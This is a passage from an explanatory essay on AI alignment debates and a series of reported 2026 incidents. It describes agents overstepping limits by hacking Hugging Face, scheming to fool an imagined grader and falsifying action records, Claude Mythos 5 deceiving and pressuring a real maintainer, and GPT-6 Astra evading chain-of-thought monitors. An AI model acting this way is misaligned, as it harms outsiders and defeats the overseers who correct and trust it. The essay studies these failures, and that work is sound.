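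Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training differs from evolution, but argue in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that the difference makes things worse. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, very little for specifying a brain, so making people real friends is a compact way for genes to make them look like good friends. Our ancestors also had to seem honest before they were clever enough to know when they could safely lie. Training adjusts billions of connections directly and can store a vast number of conversational habits, so a model can seem friendly in each situation without caring about anyone.

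That is a fair answer to anyone who expects kindness to emerge by itself. But it also weakens the squirrel example, because the more training differs from evolution, the less evolution's failures reveal about it. The remaining claim is that good behaviour in training does not establish the motive behind it, which the coin agent had already shown.

The book's case that disaster is nearly certain is much weaker than its case for worry. To justify its title, the book also has to show that developers won't notice the worst flaws or won't be able to fix them, for instance because the flaws appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built a successor. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that the book relies on premises it doesn't fully explain. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, agrees with about half of the book but counts two unstated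 premises beside the three stated ones and concludes that the book proves less than it claims. MacAskill, who puts the existential risk from AI at roughly 1% to 10%, asks how anyone can be so confident that present work on alignment will be insufficient, even with help from AI systems.

### Why the motives would have to be exactly right

Carlsmith published his essay in November 2025, shortly before joining Anthropic. He restates the book's argument as three premises: AI will have a tangle of alien drives, the world it most wants will be basically worthless to people, and a superintelligent AI will be able to take over and create that world.

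Carlsmith calls a motive "human-like" if it is built from human concepts, even if no human has that motive. A machine's desire for as many paperclips as possible counts as human-like if the machine's concept of a paperclip is the same as people's.

He has doubts about the first premise. AI systems have deceived people and resisted shutdown in tests, but mostly for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task or staying harmless. He also thinks pessimists use the evidence selectively. If Sydney's hostility was evidence that alignment is hard, the shortage of similar cases since is evidence that it is easier than they feared. Still, he finds it quite plausible that models' motives would look very strange if people understood them, and the rest of the essay supposes that they are strange.

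The second premise follows only if an AI's motives have to be exactly right. Carlsmith grants that they do for an AI that tries to shape the whole future according to its own values. If such an AI valued everything people value except variety, it might fill the galaxy with copies of one pleasant afternoon. Yudkowsky has said he expects current methods to miss human values by much more than that. He uses the term "sovereign" for an AI that people could safely trust with the whole future. Carlsmith points out that even a perfect sovereign would probably take over the world, though it would then use its power well.

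He would rather build what researchers call corrigible AI, which follows instructions and refuses to seize power or resist correction. It can leave decisions about the future to people, so it doesn't need to share all their values. It needs to recognise certain actions as off limits and reject them.

Carlsmith thinks this allows for quite strange motives. Suppose one AI cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", an alien concept that matched honesty throughout training but differs in some unusual cases. The second AI is dangerous only if it could seize power in a situation where schmonesty permits doing so and honesty forbids it. Image classifiers similarly make mistakes on doctored photographs that no person would make, but they still recognise most new photographs of cats. Recognising cats is also easier than creating the most cat-like image possible, because a search for the extreme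 will find any flaw in the concept. Carlsmith thinks rejecting forbidden actions is more like recognising cats.

The book also tends to assume that an AI would see almost no downside to taking over, so that any open-ended desire would be reason enough. But as with the sand counter, a low chance of success can make an attempt not worth making, and so can an aversion to seizing power, even when success is nearly certain. Suppose an AI values success at 5 points and failure at −10, and its aversion subtracts 3 points either way. With a 99% chance of success, an attempt is worth 4.95 − 0.1 − 3 = 1.85 points, so the AI tries. If the aversion subtracted 6 points instead, the AI would hold back. Developers can therefore try to strengthen an AI's aversion to seizing power and limit its opportunities to do so, as well as shape its goals.

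### Where strangeness still matters

An AI that pursues an ambitious goal under a rule will tend to look for ways around the rule. If it refuses to lie, it may find a plan for taking power that involves no lies. Making the rule absolute could make the AI obsess over even a tiny chance of breaking it, so Carlsmith thinks the rule should carry large but limited weight. These problems would arise even if the AI understood honesty exactly as people do.

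Developers have to predict how an AI will behave where it can do a lot of harm from how it behaves where it can't, and strangeness makes this harder because they may not understand the AI's concepts. The AI might also have an odd drive that is ambitious enough to make it scheme, and then its good behaviour in tests would be worthless as evidence. Carlsmith said he was very worried about scheming, though he had not yet seen an AI scheme to bring about an alien world.

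Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations radically unlike those in its training, because it would have more options. Carlsmith replies that developers could raise an AI's abilities only where it has no chance to seize power, then test and retrain it at the new level before giving it more freedom. They could also keep training it on a random sample of its real work, so that it couldn't tell which tasks they would check. Both precautions sound sensible, but they take time, and a company racing its competitors may skip them.

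One unconvinced reader of the essay pointed out that an AI that cares only about reward would also behave well for as long as it couldn't escape control, so good behaviour so far is weak evidence. Another expected current training to produce superficial rules that the AI's planning would work against. That objection depends on how deeply training instils such rules, which the essay doesn't settle.

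Carlsmith shows in his reply that AI with alien motives would not necessarily be fatal to humanity. He is most hopeful about AI of intermediate ability, which might do enough safety research to find a better way to build its successors. But he still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strange minds smarter than people to refuse power.

### One character among many

In a December 2025 talk based on the essay, Carlsmith also raised the possibility that training on human text makes AI human-like by default. Two months later, three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), developed that view in detail in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The idea builds on the earlier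 accounts of chatbots as role players, but it makes more definite predictions about what training will do.

One can predict the effect of rewarding a response by asking what sort of character would give it. If a model learns to answer "I don't know" when asked for instructions that are in its prompt, the Assistant should become more willing to lie in general. Training it to answer "I can't share that" would keep the instructions secret without this effect.

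The model also explains some odd behaviour. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, it went on to say that the goal was making paperclips. Its later training is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips. But paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeovers, so an AI can get even a goal that sounds alien from people.

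If the persona selection model is right, dangerous AI behaviour should come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Researchers could then use human examples of those traits to look for them in a model's activations. Adding stories about admirable AI to the training data should also improve the model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which an assistant behaved worse when its pretraining data included more descriptions of badly behaved AI, and better when it included more descriptions of well-behaved AI. They are unsure whether the theory predicts that a model's written reasoning will stay readable, because the model may not treat that text as the Assistant's thoughts.

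Some AI mistakes don't look human. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in its reasoning, said no in its answer, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a sensible character and did it badly. They may be right, but a theory that can explain any inhuman behaviour as a failed portrayal is hard to refute.

### If something other than the character is in charge

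The theory is reassuring only if the Assistant accounts for nearly everything the system does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on how much it accounts for. At one extreme, the network is like the shoggoth in the 2022 image, which has purposes of its own and could stop playing the Assistant. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own.

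An intermediate view is that the network has a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. Suppose a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice as a liar, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob really doesn't know about them, so he isn't lying and a test of the character's honesty would find nothing wrong, even though the system still deceives the user.

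Some evidence counts against a full shoggoth. Outside the usual chat format, trained models mostly just continue the text. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 treated an unformatted request for a poem about cats as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file.

But a coin-flip experiment shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect text the model writes in the user's voice. The researchers wrote a user message promising Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless probability problem if a coin landed heads and a request for help poisoning a water supply if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, the model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability before its later training and strongly favoured the preferred task afterwards. The model might have acquired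 its own preferences, or the Assistant's traits might have spread into everything the model writes.

Marks and colleagues don't claim to know which view is correct. Reinforcement learning has produced superhuman Go players without any human examples, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a human character. Companies greatly expanded their use of reinforcement learning during 2025. Marks and colleagues didn't find their theory less useful that year, but they accept that this could change.

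### Insecure code and a villain

The persona selection model seems to explain emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered and named in early 2025. They trained models to answer coding requests with code that had security flaws. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, and some expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't appear when the training code was secure, or when the prompts presented the insecure code as educational.

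The second comparison is more informative because the code was flawed there too, and only what it implied about its author changed. Suppose a model initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being careful and 1% to it being malicious. A careful assistant puts a flaw in 1% of its programs, and a malicious one in 50%. After one flawed program, the probability of malice is about 34%, and after two it is about 96%. If the user had asked for flawed code, either character would have written it, and the probability would stay at 1%. Marks and colleagues think training resembles this kind of updating, but they doubt that this fully explains it.

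Researchers have found traces of the bad character inside models. In GPT-4o, a feature that strongly controlled the misbehaviour was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues studied four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) and found that harmful training strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening a single feature made a well-behaved model give misaligned responses up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features could bring misaligned models nearly back to normal. The team searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

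The character account leaves a good deal unexplained. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that it doesn't predict how coherent the bad character will be, or whether that character explains everything the model does. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says it is an open question why the effect spreads so widely, and notes that different training produces different kinds of misconduct. Training on insecure code tends to lead to control-seeking and privacy violations, while training on bad advice leads to directly harmful recommendations.

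Pretraining may matter more for some tasks than for others. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this in a small artificial world by varying how much of the misaligned material a model saw in pretraining. The amount made little difference to how far misalignment spread from an easy task, but for a hard task, the ratio of the spread to the effect on the task itself rose from about 0.20 to 0.37.

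Pessimists and optimists can both cite these results. Developers trained a narrow behaviour and got a broad motive they hadn't asked for, as the book would predict. But the motive came from human stories, people could recognise it at once, and changing the context of the training prevented it, all of which supports the optimists. Emergent misalignment is therefore good evidence that training can produce motives people would reject, but it is poor evidence that those motives will be non-human.

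A villainous persona learned from human writing could still be hard to remove. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) recounts how Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic produced emergent misalignment under realistic conditions in 2025. Standard alignment training made the model behave safely in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Two incidents in summer 2026 also involved agentic work. The misalignment disappeared when the team gave the model documents that broke the association between cheating on tasks and being bad. Evan Hubinger has warned that the problem may become much worse once models think of themselves as superhuman AI, because people write far more darkly about superhuman AI than about chatbots.

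## Summer 2026: two incidents that tested whether human values carry over

In July 2026 AI agents attacked real people and organisations during two cybersecurity tests, one at OpenAI and one at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates leading models. An agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Nobody had told these agents to attack outsiders, and there is good evidence that they could recognise such attacks as wrong. This casts some doubt on the hope that a model trained on human writing will act on human values as well as understand them.

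### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to use a specified flaw in a target program to obtain a secret string, called a flag, and the instructions ruled out other methods. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports an estimate that about 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' full chains of thought.

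OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. On 8 July, one agent with an impossible task found it could leave messages for the others, and about 1,200 agents eventually used this unauthorised message board. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the flags. They held off submitting them because they believed a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw, and they spent the next few days trying to fool this grader. As far as the investigators could tell, no such grader existed, so the agents could have had full marks almost at once.

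Many of the agents hoped that data held by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, would reveal how the grader worked. OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that were active on the message board as the attack accelerated. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), the agents reached internal credentials, a database and five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it had shipped.

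Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Most of the other agents had already stopped by then, probably because an unrelated process had ended their runs. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed the incident on 21 July. According to The Record, Hugging Face had meanwhile used an open-weight model on its own machines to analyse the attack, and complained that usage policies had blocked its investigators but not the attacker.

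Agents had already been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and on 4 July their activity overloaded an internal system. OpenAI paused some tests, deleted the messages and resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also found its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour. In one training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings.

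### What the agents wrote

The agents' chains of thought make it hard to explain the attack as a misunderstanding. In the transcripts they checked for this, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

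A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another kept using stolen credentials but decided that interfering with Hugging Face's running machines would be too great an ethical risk. Ethical concerns like these rarely changed what an agent did. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but the agent didn't do so in any of them. One agent reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task.

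Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, and 66 were also interested more broadly in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure. Their goal was only to pass a test, so this resembles Bostrom's prediction that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to acquire resources. But the agents may have been following habits from training. About 95% of those involved were copies of an internal research model that, according to CyberScoop, OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents.

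The agents treated one another rather well. They shared discoveries that didn't help their own tasks, and some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail. One had promised to run such an experiment, tried to put it off, then went ahead because "continuity and fairness says go". Loyalty and keeping one's word had carried over from human culture or from training in teamwork, but the agents, like people in gangs, applied them to their peers and not to the company they were robbing.

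Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, observed that the agents kept to a limit against deceiving people while breaking other limits. In the clearest case in the transcripts, an agent that had gained access to an email account considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It first asked for permission on the message board. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent obeyed.

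If Pachocki is right, training can make one value hold in a situation nobody planned for while others fail. That would be a reason to study which values generalise and why, instead of asking whether a model is aligned as a whole. But the evidence for this limit is thin. Wijk and colleagues describe one vetoed email, and they also found that some agents wrote innocent-sounding descriptions for harmful material submitted to Hugging Face, which could have misled anyone who read them.

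In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents also made small falsifications to the record of their actions, to test ways of fooling the grader they imagined. They showed no similar interest in disguising their chains of thought. These findings depend heavily on AI analysis, because many transcripts were millions of words long. The investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and warn that it often adopted the agents' point of view. They didn't catch it lying but aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

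### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

In its test later the same month, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

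In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to press its maintainer into approving it. The maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts, had no part in the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. But Mythos 5 lacked whatever limit had kept OpenAI's agents from deceiving people. Both companies' models learn from human writing, which suggests that such a limit depends on later training or on the situation.

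The model's reasoning changed during the attack. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, Mythos 5 at first rejected one plan because real-world harm was "completely off the table". It then wavered on whether it was in a simulation, eventually wrote that "the consequences are genuine", and continued the attack.

One innocent explanation is that the model believed the maintainer was fictional and so thought it was harming nobody. AISI initially couldn't tell how far this was true, so Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident without an internet connection.

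During a long task, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information, each indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person or that the internet was real. In some replays, the model continued its task while another AI supplied realistic responses to its actions. In others, the researchers stopped to ask it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

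After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it was left to continue, it attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions.

The team then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack. The model still attacked in three of 25 replays. The instruction stopped most of the attacks, whereas evidence that someone would be hurt had stopped none. This somewhat supports Carlsmith's hope that an AI could be safe by refusing forbidden actions, even if it doesn't share all human values. But 12% is a high failure rate for such a plain instruction, and with only 25 replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

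Anthropic had found a similar gap in its own investigation of earlier incidents. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), covers four cases in which Claude models reached real systems after being wrongly told that they were in a simulation without internet access. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, fresh copies of Mythos 5 that examined the evidence from one of these incidents piece by piece judged it to come from real systems 79% of the time. The copy that carried out the attack had recognised this in only 1% of its actions.

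### Newer models

Mythos 5 was the worst case, but in AISI's replays, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers instead asked just whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear only for Mythos 5 and the two Opus models.

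Anthropic's tests suggest improvement. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time in simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. In a replay from one point in the original transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and three other models between 0% and 13%, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

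The newer Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in AISI's replays. However, its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, and models that suspect this generally don't attack, so the result may be less reassuring than it sounds. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because that model recognised the simulation too often for its results to mean much.

### Excuses, or values it never had

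Järviniemi and colleagues think the evidence supports motivated reasoning, in which a wish to reach some conclusion distorts the argument for it. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification in the models' answers. For instance, the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, from which Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI. Plenty of human programmers use such assistants, so the file wasn't evidence either way. All the invalid justifications pointed towards a simulation rather than a real person, whereas careless errors should have pointed in both directions.

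This failing is common in people. A manager who wants to dismiss a troublesome employee may find one flaw after another in their work and sincerely believe in all of them. On this reading, Mythos 5 had learned that harming strangers is wrong and also, perhaps from people, how to rationalize acting against that knowledge.

The other reading is that the model never held the value, but had learned what a decent person would answer and had separately learned to finish tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz leans toward this reading of the incident with OpenAI's agents, which he calls "a total failure of alignment training" in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*.

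The replays don't settle the matter. People who rationalise usually need an excuse they can believe. If the models were rationalising in the same way, they should have attacked less often as evidence mounted that the maintainer was real, and they didn't. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, and a model that never considers the victim needs no excuse. But an indifferent model would have had no obvious reason to reject real-world harm at the start, or to argue so one-sidedly later.

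A better explanation is Järviniemi and colleagues' suggestion that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over well to direct questions but badly to long, difficult tasks, though they would need details of the training to check. MacDiarmid's team saw the same pattern in 2025, when standard training made a model safe in conversation but not as an agent. In people as well as models, a value can be real in one setting and nearly absent in another.

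### How much the test conditions explain

Both tests pushed the models towards misconduct. Many of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible, and AISI's were misconfigured, with no apparent solution. AISI also hadn't forbidden social engineering. In an explanation quoted by Cyber Daily, it said that doing so hadn't clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training. The replays started when Mythos 5 was already about to attack, so they measure how readily it stops better than how readily it begins.

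The testers had also switched off cyber safeguards, including classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous hacking. This makes the tests a poor guide to how often customers would see such attacks. It matters less for the question of values, because the model kept its own training, and a model whose values reliably governed its actions wouldn't have needed a classifier to stop it from deceiving a stranger. The internal OpenAI model is a weaker example, since the company never intended to release it.

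### Knowing a norm and following it

As Belrose and Pope had expected, Mythos 5 had learned moral judgements well enough to identify who would be harmed and explain why the attack was out of scope. But even after alignment training, its knowledge of what people value did not motivate it to act accordingly.

The incidents are partly consistent with the reply that AI isn't alien. People would recognise the motives on display, which were to pass a test, to help one's peers and to avoid giving up, and the persona selection model allows for a character that makes excuses. But the reply was meant to reassure, and it offers little reassurance if a humanlike agent can talk itself into harming people. Developers also can't find such an agent by interviewing it, since Mythos 5 gave the right answers.

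A model's excuses can also mislead anyone who reads its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues point to Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in the company's own incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour in AISI's test immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. A monitor that checks a model's actions against the evidence the model had should do better than one that relies on the model's account of its situation.

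## September to December 2026: GPT-6 Astra and the decline in readable reasoning

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. This was a setback for the hope that people could oversee AI by reading its reasoning. It has less bearing on whether AI minds are alien, because a model's reasoning can become harder to read without the model becoming less humanlike.

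OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the detailed results. OpenAI used three kinds of monitor. One read the prompts and the chain of thought. Another read the prompts, the answers and the actions, meaning the commands the model ran and their output. The third read everything, like the monitors OpenAI uses on the released model. GPT-5.6 Sol acted as the monitor, mostly on the tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025.

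Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths, though the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. Monitors that read everything also did worse at most lengths, including the longest. Monitors that read only the actions did better on Astra, but were still much less accurate than monitors that read the reasoning.

The improvement from actions alone is only partly good news. On the health and science question tests, Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the information that had influenced them. On a third test, Astra scored better because it concealed a violation less skillfully than Sol did. On the other tests, the difference came mostly from the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

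### Shorter reasoning

Most of the drop comes from Astra writing less, and sometimes writing nothing. Suppose a monitor catches 50% of either model's misbehaviour when the chain of thought is short and 80% when it is long. If Sol writes a long chain of thought 80% of the time and Astra 30% of the time, the monitor would catch 74% of Sol's misbehaviour and 59% of Astra's. To control for length, OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length.

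In longer reasoning, the gap largely closed on ShadeArena, Impossible Coding Tasks and Health Queries: Missing Evidence, but it persisted on Destructive Actions and Health Queries: Patient Opinion. On those last two, something planted in the prompt changed how often Astra gave certain answers, but in its reasoning Astra argued for each answer as if it had reached that answer independently. Older models had done the same in the hint tests.

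Impossible Coding Tasks was also an exception at short lengths, where Astra stayed harder to monitor partly because it described its workarounds in milder words. Sol tended to write that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often called its workaround a normal way of organising code. OpenAI considers this consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, which AISI had suspected in Claude Mythos 5, but doesn't treat it as proof of deliberate concealment.

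Comparing the models when they write the same amount helps explain the drop, but people don't use them that way. At medium reasoning effort, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower on almost every test.

When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model often got past those that read only its reasoning and sometimes past those that read more. OpenAI also doubts that it could reliably catch Astra deliberately doing badly on a test. But it found no evidence that Astra can hide a code in ordinary-looking reasoning. In one experiment, Astra had to secretly solve maths problems while it worked on programming tasks. The problems were hard enough that it had to write out its working, and a monitor that read everything always noticed. OpenAI concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misconduct that needs no written reasoning.

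In *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's claims about hidden codes go beyond its evidence. The monitor in the maths experiment was looking specifically for irrelevant mathematics, which is unusually easy to recognise. He also points out that a task can require written reasoning without requiring anything incriminating in it, just as someone planning a revolution may need to write down train times but not the reason for the trip.

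### Control over the chain of thought

Controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about what to write in its chain of thought. Researchers measure it as an early warning, because a model that can't change its reasoning on request probably can't change it to mislead a monitor either.

OpenAI used a test called CoT-Control, which has over 13,000 tasks. Each combines an ordinary problem with a rule for the reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters or avoiding certain words. The researchers who introduced the test in early 2026 found that models mostly broke such rules in their reasoning but readily followed them in their answers, according to *The First Few Tokens Matter*. That finding was one of the better reasons to trust written reasoning.

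Long reasoning is harder to control than short reasoning, so OpenAI compared chains of thought of between 750 and 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Chains of thought that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one example, the models had to alternate capital and small letters while they solved a physics problem. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning discussing whether to follow the rule and didn't follow it. Sol wrote mostly symbols instead of prose. Astra followed the rule from the first word. All three models got the right answer. In another example, the models had to think about anything except the question, which was who was known as the "masked man on the white horse". Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly, presumably because it could recall the name without working it out.

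In AISI's own test of control, Astra followed the rule in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. AISI also found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than earlier models' and contained more phrases with no clear meaning, though people could generally still understand it.

The early 2026 finding may have been less reassuring than it seemed. *The First Few Tokens Matter* traces much of the apparent lack of control to the first word. Qwen3-32B, an open model, started its reasoning with "Okay" more than 99% of the time, whether or not it had been given a rule, so it often broke the rule immediately. Preventing it from starting with "Okay" or "Alright" raised its average score for following the rules from 7.8% to 25.4%. Showing it an example as well raised the score to 49%.

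The same researchers compared 12 models and found that those better at adding things to their reasoning, or at changing its style, were mostly easier to monitor, but those better at leaving things out were sometimes harder to monitor. Leaving things out is also closer to what a deceptive model would need to do. Astra's improvement is worrying partly because it covered all eight kinds of rule that OpenAI tested, including rules about avoiding certain words.

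### How much Astra can do without writing

Astra can also solve much harder problems before it writes anything. Researchers measure this ability as a time horizon. They estimate how long people take to solve various problems, make the model answer each one immediately, and fit a curve to its results. The horizon is the human solving time at which the model succeeds half the time. With a ten-minute horizon, a model can immediately solve about half of the problems that take a person ten minutes.

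AISI put Astra's horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. It warned that Astra's figure might be too high because of contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's training data.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the team behind the earlier study "Think Fast", tested a wider range of abilities with 37 sets of problems, including science questions, puzzles and programming tasks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, which made the horizon hard to estimate, because fitting a curve requires failures as well as successes. The first estimate, which used only the sets with short answers, was 150 minutes, but the data put almost no upper limit on it.

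They then added ten imaginary sets of problems that would take people two to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range of eight minutes to an hour. They think the true figure is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. When a reader questioned the assumption, they replied that Astra already failed most of the puzzles in some of the existing sets. For example, it solved only 31% of the sudokus. When they instead left out the sets that Astra had nearly mastered, they got about nine minutes, which they think is probably too low.

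Astra's success rate falls gradually as problems get longer, rather than dropping sharply at the horizon. If a problem takes a person *t* minutes, the fitted curve gives Astra a success rate of 1 / (1 + (*t*/18.7)^0.554). That is about 80% for a problem that takes a minute and a half, 50% for 19 minutes, and 34% for an hour. A model that had to carry out a long plan without writing anything would therefore fail often.

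Even so, the horizon increased much faster than the researchers had expected. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that it could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Contamination is unlikely to explain the whole increase, since Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets.

Some of the largest gains were on problems whose steps have to happen in order. In one set, the model follows a chain of up to ten look-ups, each depending on the one before. GPT-5.5 got 63% of these right, and Astra got all of them. A transformer with a limited number of layers is supposed to need written reasoning for this sort of problem.

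Astra could also make use of text with no reasoning in it. When the researchers put the numbers from 1 to 500 after competition maths problems, its accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points, though the numbers helped much less on most other problem sets. Rows of dots hadn't helped the models that Wei and Lanham's teams tested in 2022 and 2023. The numbers presumably give the network more places to do its calculations, but reading them reveals nothing about those calculations.

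Readers of the estimate disagreed about how dangerous such a horizon is. One argued that a person needs only a few minutes of thought to decide that they want to escape and to think of harmless-looking ways to investigate. Another replied that even an hour isn't enough to plan how to evade good monitors, but doubted that companies would have them. Korbak and colleagues had argued that the most serious harms would probably require written reasoning. That argument still holds for long and difficult plans, but Astra needs to write out its reasoning for fewer tasks than earlier models did.

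### Recurrent depth

About two days before the release, the news site The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, a design also known as a looped transformer. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. Sebastian Raschka, who writes books about how to build language models, explains the design using Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model:

1. The model turns its input into lists of numbers and passes them through 22 layers in order, as an ordinary transformer does.
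2. It feeds the result back into the first layer and runs it through the same 22 layers again.
3. It then produces one token, adds it to the text and starts again.

Each token gets 44 rounds of processing, although the model stores the connections for only 22 layers. The tiny two-layer transformer described earlier had to write down 16 halfway through its sum. If it ran its layers twice, and they could do different operations the second time, it could reach the answer, 70, without writing anything first.

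Reasoning in continuous states removes much more of the text than looping does. A looped model still has to produce a token after a limited number of rounds. A model that reasons in continuous states feeds the numbers from its top layer back in as its next input, in place of a word, and can do this many times before it writes anything. With 22 layers, two loops allow 44 rounds in a row between tokens, while 100 continuous states would allow about 2,200.

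The difference between the two designs would shrink if developers used many more loops. Raschka describes a research model from 2025 whose users could choose 8, 32 or 64 loops. That model could still write a chain of thought, but it would have needed it for fewer things.

In their August 2026 comparison of written reasoning with reasoning in continuous states, Ferreira and colleagues measured how often a hint left a visible contradiction in a model's working. When a hint had changed the answer to a maths problem, the answer did not match the last line of the working 79% of the time, compared with 4% when the hint had not changed the answer.

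The team also translated the continuous states into words. On maths, a monitor that read these translations did about as well as one that read normal written steps, but on common-sense questions the translations were mostly uninformative. These results give some hope that people could monitor a model that doesn't reason in readable text, but they are weak evidence about Astra. All the models were versions of one small network with about a billion parameters, the researchers had deliberately trained them to rely on hints, and none of them used recurrent depth.

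### What caused the drop?

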